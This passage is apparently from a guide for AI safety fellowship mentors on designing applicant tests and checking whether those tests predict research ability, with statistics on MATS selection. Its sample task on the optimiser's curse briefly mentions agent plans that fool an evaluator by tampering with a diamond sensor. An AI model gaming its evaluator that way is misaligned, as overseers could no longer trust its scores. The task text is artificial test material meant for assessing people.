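> An evaluator scores several plans. Each score is the plan's true value plus an error, and every plan's error is zero on average. An agent carries out the plan with the highest score.
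>
> Step 1. For every plan, the average score equals the true value.
>
> Step 2. The agent always carries out one of these plans.
>
> Step 3. Therefore, the average score of whichever plan the agent carries out equals that plan's average true value.
>
> Step 4. So if a developer lets the agent act only when the top score is at least 10, the plans it carries out will be worth at least 10 on average.

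Applicants find the mistake, give an example that proves it is one, and explain whether it matters.

A weak answer is that the evaluator might be biased. That is a fair worry about using the result, but the argument assumes that errors average zero, so pointing out possible bias doesn't identify a mistake in the reasoning.

The mistake is in step 3. Step 1 is true of any plan chosen before the scoring, but the agent chooses afterwards, and the top score often belongs to a plan that was overrated by chance. Suppose two plans are both worth 0, and a separate coin toss gives each a score of 1 or −1. The top score is 1 unless both tosses give −1, so it is 1 three times out of four and averages 0.5. The chosen plan is still worth 0. With ten such plans, the top score averages more than 0.99.

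A strong applicant might notice that step 4 fails even when there is only one plan and step 3 is therefore true. If the plan is worth 0 and a coin toss gives it a score of 10 or −10, the developer lets the agent act only when the score is 10, and then gets 0. Scoring the chosen plan again with a fresh error fixes step 3, since the new score is right on average, but not step 4, because a developer who lets the agent act only when the second score is high is again selecting for errors that raise the score.

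If all the errors follow the same bell curve and the developer knows nothing else about the plans, the plan with the top score is still the best choice despite the mistake. The mistake becomes dangerous when the developer trusts the score in deciding whether to act at all. A very good applicant might add that even a corrected version would assume that errors are zero on average, which excludes the more worrying case of plans that reliably fool the evaluator, for example by tampering with the diamond sensor.

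This example is too easy to use, because a current model would probably recognise the mistake, which statisticians call the optimiser's curse. But models do miss subtler flaws. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs in which referees had found 24 errors. It found 54% of the errors when asked directly, and 66% when it first rewrote each proof as small self-contained steps. In both cases, about a quarter of the errors it reported were not among those the referees had found.

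*LeanPRM* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and all four commercial systems misjudged the same 26 of 200 proofs. Fewer than 26 of the flaws are safe to use, because objecting one step too late could count as misjudging a proof, and some of the 26 depended on conventions, such as whether an argument that stops early counts as wrong.

One flaw that Barkallah and colleagues describe would be a good pattern to copy. A proof shows that a set can't contain both a number and its negative, then relies on the stronger claim that all the set's nonzero members have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. Step 3 of the illustration makes a similar mistake by treating a fact about each plan as a fact about the chosen plan.

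Mentors can find real flaws by asking a model to prove a claim from their own unpublished notes and keeping a proof that looks convincing but is wrong. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) links to AI solutions and referees' reports on them, but applicants could look those up, and many of the solutions would take a specialist to follow.

Before using the task, the mentor should test it on several of the strongest models, several times each. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos warn in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that one prompt isn't enough to learn what a model can do. The tests should include the exact instructions applicants will see, because a model told there is a flaw will look harder for it. Astra cost about $3.60 a problem in First Proof's test, so 20 runs at that price would cost around $72.

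It also helps to include a sound argument among the flawed ones, without saying which it is, and to take marks off for false objections. Applicants who copy a model's list of errors without checking it will then lose marks for any false objections it contains.

If the models find every flaw, the mentor can use the task in a supervised session instead, or give more weight to the question about whether the result matters. That question may be harder for models, but graders will also disagree about it more. A task that passes the trial needs another trial before the next cohort, since the second version of Hume's test remained useful for only several months.

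## Checking whether the test picks the right people

Mentors can compare test scores with three later outcomes. Within weeks, they know whether a stream wanted the applicant. After a few months, they know how well the fellow did during the program. The most important outcome is whether the person goes on to do good research, but that takes years to find out. Most of the evidence on MATS's tests concerns the first outcome, and nearly all of it comes from empirical applicants.

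A mentor's choice of an applicant is weak evidence that the applicant will do good research. Mentors often see the test score before choosing, so the score can predict their choices simply because they trust it, even if it is unrelated to research ability.

Even if mentors never see the score, a test that predicts their choices may not predict later research. Suppose the test has a correlation of 0.3 with mentors' choices, and those choices have a correlation of 0.3 with later research. The correlation between the test and later research could still be anything from -0.82 to 1. If the test's only link to research is through what mentors look for, that correlation is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is close to useless.

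### Predicting whom the streams want

The research-taste test had an AUC of 0.634 for predicting whom the streams would rank, barely higher than the 0.624 MATS found for the application score on the same people. The streams apparently saw the test results, since MATS credits them with disregarding the high scores of applicants flagged for AI misuse. Part of the 0.634 may therefore reflect the streams' trust in the test.

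Combining the two scores should help because they are almost unrelated. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports an AUC of 0.669 for the combination, 0.045 higher than for the application score alone. The 95% interval for the gain runs from -0.005 to 0.095, and MATS concludes that no single addition helps substantially. But if both scores follow bell curves, two unrelated scores this weak should reach only about 0.68 together, so the gain is about as large as a useful new test of similar strength could produce.

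Streams ranked 47% of applicants with the highest grade, and the share fell with each lower grade, to 12% at the lowest. But the scores of ranked and unranked applicants overlap heavily. According to MATS, a quarter of the ranked applicants scored below 49.9, while the median unranked applicant scored 50.4.

Only some streams used the test. The people who took it had stronger applications, with an average score of 2.68 compared with 2.25 for those who didn't. Streams ranked 26% of the people who took the test and 11% of the rest, but the difference in applications could explain much of that gap.

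MATS also thinks the AUC overstates how well the test would work on everyone, but that isn't obvious. Studying only strong applicants usually makes a score look less predictive. For example, MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the application score an AUC of 0.624 among test takers and 0.678 among all the empirical applicants who reached the streams. A better reason for caution is that the streams that asked for the test probably cared about its results, so the same scores might have predicted less in other streams.

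MATS has published no such figures for a theory task. The closest thing to a selection essay is the policy and governance writing test, which 82 people took. The 16 people that streams ranked and the 66 they didn't rank had the same average score, 3.2, although MATS's conclusions describe the ranked group's scores as visibly higher. The sample is too small to show that written tests don't work, but a theory mentor shouldn't assume that an essay score predicts even which applicants that mentor will choose.

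MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counted how many of five measures each empirical applicant was above the median on. This count had an AUC of 0.680 for predicting which applicants streams ranked, about the same as the application score alone. The count looks more impressive at the extremes, where streams ranked 16 of the 24 applicants who were above the median on all five measures and 8 of the 91 who were above it on none, but few applicants are at either extreme. The count also partly reflects who took the optional test, because MATS treated a missing score as not above the median.

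### Choosing a cut-off

A mentor could use the grades to decide which answers to read. If an assistant graded all 393 answers and the mentor read only the 228 with the top two grades, the mentor would have 42% less to read, saving more than 27 hours at ten minutes an answer. The mentor would still read answers from 75 of the 103 people whom streams ranked, but would miss the other 28, three of whom MATS had flagged for AI misuse.

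The last column of this table shows how many ranked applicants a mentor would keep, on average, by reading the same number of answers at random:

| Grades the mentor reads | Answers read | Ranked applicants kept | Kept by reading at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top grade only | 55 | 26 | 14 |
| Top two | 228 | 75 | 60 |
| Top three | 319 | 94 | 84 |
| All, including flagged answers | 393 | 103 | 103 |

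So at the second cut-off, the test keeps about 15 people whom a random cut would have lost. The first answers dropped include proportionally fewer ranked applicants than the next group. Dropping the lowest grade and the flagged answers removes 74 answers and loses nine ranked applicants, or one for every eight answers. Dropping the third grade as well removes another 91 answers and loses 19 more ranked applicants, or one for every five.

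A mentor with three places may not mind losing 28 of 103 acceptable people, but the table doesn't show whether the best applicants were among the 28. It also relies on the streams' choices being correct, and some of the 28 might have turned out badly, while some of the people nobody ranked might have done well.

### Predicting how well fellows do

The clearest results on performance concern the CodeSignal coding test, which predicted admission but not mentors' later ratings. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives the figures by cohort:

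| Cohort | AUC for predicting admission | Rank correlation with ratings | Fellows in the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | -0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | -0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 71 |

Combining the three cohorts gives a correlation of about -0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly -0.23 to 0.05.

References from AI safety organisations show a similar but smaller gap between selection and performance. They predicted ranking in summer 2026 better than any other type of reference. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that fellows in cohort 9.0 who had such a referee received an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the rest. Once MATS accounted for its central reviewers' scores, knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not improve the prediction of their rating.

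Together, the application features explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS concludes that reviewers can hope to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking applicants within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

Human judgment of the applications seems to have helped a little. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares four scores from human reviewers with three counts of skills that a language model extracted from CVs. The human scores explained 16% of the variation in ratings in one cohort and 18% in another. The counts explained 5% and 6%, but three random numbers would explain about 4% and 5% by chance in samples of this size. MATS considers the comparison unfair to the model because the counts are only the simplest part of its 2026 method.

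Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. MATS found that these ratings mostly reflect one overall impression, so a test that predicts all four has passed closer to one check than four. Mentors also often rate fellows they chose themselves, and may be slow to see a choice as a mistake.

Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 over four cohorts, even though MATS changed its selection process. MATS suspects that the applicant pool limits quality more than the process does. Alternatively, mentors may be comparing fellows with other fellows they have known. A typical fellow would then get about 7 even if every cohort were better than the last, and the ratings couldn't show whether selection had improved.

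None of this covers the research-taste test, which MATS doesn't appear to have compared with ratings of the summer 2026 fellows.

### How selection hides a test's value

Mentors rate only the people they admit, which weakens the correlation between test scores and ratings. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose a fellow's performance is the sum of their mathematical and philosophical skill, and a mentor admits three people who score 9 and 3, 6 and 6, and 3 and 9 respectively. All three perform equally well, so the mentor's records show no link between mathematics and performance. An applicant with 3 in both would have performed half as well, but the mentor turned that person down and so has no rating for them.

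Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated this with 100,000 students. Their performance depended equally on test score and research experience, plus a large element of chance. Test scores had a correlation of 0.50 with performance among all the students, but only 0.22 among the 23% who were admitted because they had the best predicted performance. In the lower half of those admitted, the correlation was 0.02, because students with low test scores almost always had a lot of experience to make up for them.

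The effect is worse when a program relies too much on the test. In another run, Small gave the test twice the weight of experience in admissions, although the two still mattered equally for performance. Among the admitted students, the test's correlation with performance fell to 0.03, while experience's correlation was 0.43. In the lower half, the test's correlation was -0.30, because students with high scores got in with little experience and then did badly.

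In all three cohorts, fellows with higher CodeSignal coding scores tended to get lower ratings for commitment to the mission, with correlations of -0.29, -0.33 and -0.14. The selection process may have caused this. An applicant with little visible commitment probably needed a strong coding score to get in, which would produce a negative correlation among fellows even if coding scores and commitment were unrelated among applicants.

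MATS recommends that its next round drop CodeSignal or rely on it less. The simulation supports relying on it less. When the test and experience were weighted correctly, both correlated positively with performance among those admitted. So a score with no correlation is either irrelevant or weighted too heavily, and the remedy in both cases is to reduce its weight. Dropping CodeSignal entirely is riskier, because mentors have seen few fellows with very low coding scores and don't know how they would do.

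A mentor who has kept every applicant's score can try to correct for the restriction. Let r be the correlation among fellows, and let u be the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of applicants' scores divided by that of fellows' scores. The estimated correlation among all applicants is then ru/√(1 + r²(u² − 1)). If r is 0.2 and u is 2, the estimate is 0.4/√1.12, or about 0.38. The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that the mentor selected only on this score, which is rarely true. It also leaves a correlation of zero at zero, so it can't recover the value of a test that was weighted so heavily in selection that its correlation among fellows disappeared.

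Some researchers object to the correction itself. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of research on the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school, discusses corrections that raised a correlation from 0.25 to 0.50. It argues that corrected figures can make a test look more useful for actual decisions than it is. The corrected figure is closer to the truth when a mentor uses the test to screen 200 varied applicants, but the mentor should expect a lower correlation when using it to choose among 20 strong finalists.

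### Predicting later research

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for predicting which alumni had published after the program. MATS fitted and tested each model on the same people, which inflates the AUCs. The highest AUC comes from 21 alumni and has a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.97. In the two cohorts where reviewers had scored applicants' publication records, that score contributed most to the predictions, so the models may largely show that people who have published will publish again.

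Publications are also a narrow measure of theoretical work. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a report on a 2024 survey, found that 68% of the alumni who responded had published alignment work during or since the program, most often as a post on LessWrong. A count of journal and conference papers would miss those posts, including much of the work on agent foundations.

The closest long-term study of selection for research careers comes from medicine. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,659 graduates of American programs that train doctors to do research. Grades, entrance exam scores and other application data didn't predict who later worked in a research setting or spent at least half their time on research. For 593 students at two medical schools, the data also included admissions committees' overall scores, which took account of essays, letters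 and interviews. Those scores didn't help predict who would drop out or how many papers a student's PhD would produce.

This is discouraging, but range restriction applies here too, since all of these people had got in. Brass and colleagues suggest that the committees' scores may have varied too little among them. They also treated an AUC below 0.70 as inadequate, so their results don't rule out weak relationships. MATS's research-taste test would also fall short of that standard. Whether someone works in research is also a cruder outcome than how good their research is.

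### Why one theory stream can't settle the matter

A theory stream that takes three fellows per cohort needs five cohorts to reach 15 fellows. Suppose the mentor finds a correlation of 0.3 between their test scores and the quality of their research. Fisher's transformation is the usual way to find the uncertainty. It converts the correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of fellows.

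The value of z is 0.31 and its standard error is 1/√12, or 0.29. The 95% interval for z is 0.31 ± 1.96 × 0.29, or about -0.26 to 0.88, which corresponds to a correlation between about -0.25 and 0.70. If the correlation were -0.25, the mentor would do slightly better by preferring people with low scores, while a correlation of 0.70 would make this one of the best selection tests anyone has used.

If the observed correlation were 0.3, the stream would need 44 fellows before the confidence interval excluded zero, which would take 15 cohorts. Range restriction increases the number needed. If a test's true correlation of 0.50 among applicants falls to 0.22 among fellows, as in Small's simulation, a study needs about 160 fellows to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even if all 36 people who ticked theory and received offers in summer 2026 had joined theory streams, MATS would need five cohorts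 of that size to reach 160.

### What a mentor can do

Mentors can start by keeping every applicant's scores on each criterion, along with the graders' reasons, the question and the rubric. Without these records, a mentor who has worked with a fellow for three months can easily remember liking their answer more than they did. It also helps to have someone who hasn't seen the scores judge the fellows' final work. MATS already grades fellows' research plans and reports, though MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* warns against treating those grades as a close substitute for mentors' ratings. An outside reader's opinion is still useful as a second measure of how well a fellow did, since that reader didn't choose the fellow.

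Several streams can set the same task and pool the results. One mentor may give a 7 where another would give a 9, so it is safer to compare fellows only within a stream. For each pair of fellows with the same mentor, the streams check whether the one with the higher test score also got the higher rating. Five streams with three fellows each provide 15 such pairs per cohort, but the pairs overlap, so they give less information than 15 independent comparisons. If the test is useless, the higher scorer will get the higher rating about half the time. Streams should also keep their own results, because a proof task could predict ratings well in Demski's stream and badly in Butlin's, and the pooled figure would hide that.

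The mentor can learn more by admitting a few people from just below the cut-off, chosen by lot. If the mentor chose them by impression, most would have some other strength that makes up for the low score, and the comparison would have the same problem as before. The stipend for one MATS fellow is nearly $18,000, but the test barely distinguishes between people near the cut-off, so the mentor probably loses little by choosing at random. Admitting someone from much further down would reveal more about the test, but with a greater risk of wasting the place.

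Rejected applicants are the largest neglected source of evidence. A stream with 100 applicants and three places rejects 97 people per cohort. If their scores correlated at 0.3 with their later research, the 95% interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.47, which is much narrower than the interval from five cohorts of fellows. The mentor should analyse rejected applicants separately from fellows, because otherwise the effect of the fellowship would be mistaken for an effect of the test.

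Many rejected applicants can still be reached. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 said they had applied before. The form didn't ask when they had applied, and knowing that would have made their earlier answers easier to find. A survey of the rest would probably get few replies, because the 2024 survey reached only 72 people, or 46% of the alumni it covered. Mentors can instead ask on the application form for permission to look up each applicant's public work later.

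Fellowships should decide in advance when to measure applicants' later work and what to count, so that they can't pick whichever outcome makes the test look good. For theorists, one option is to wait three years and then have two researchers read each applicant's best piece of work without knowing the applicant's test score or whether the fellowship accepted them. By then the mentor will probably have replaced the original test question because AI models could answer it. The old scores will still help in judging the current test if the new question tests the same skills and graders have kept the same rubric.
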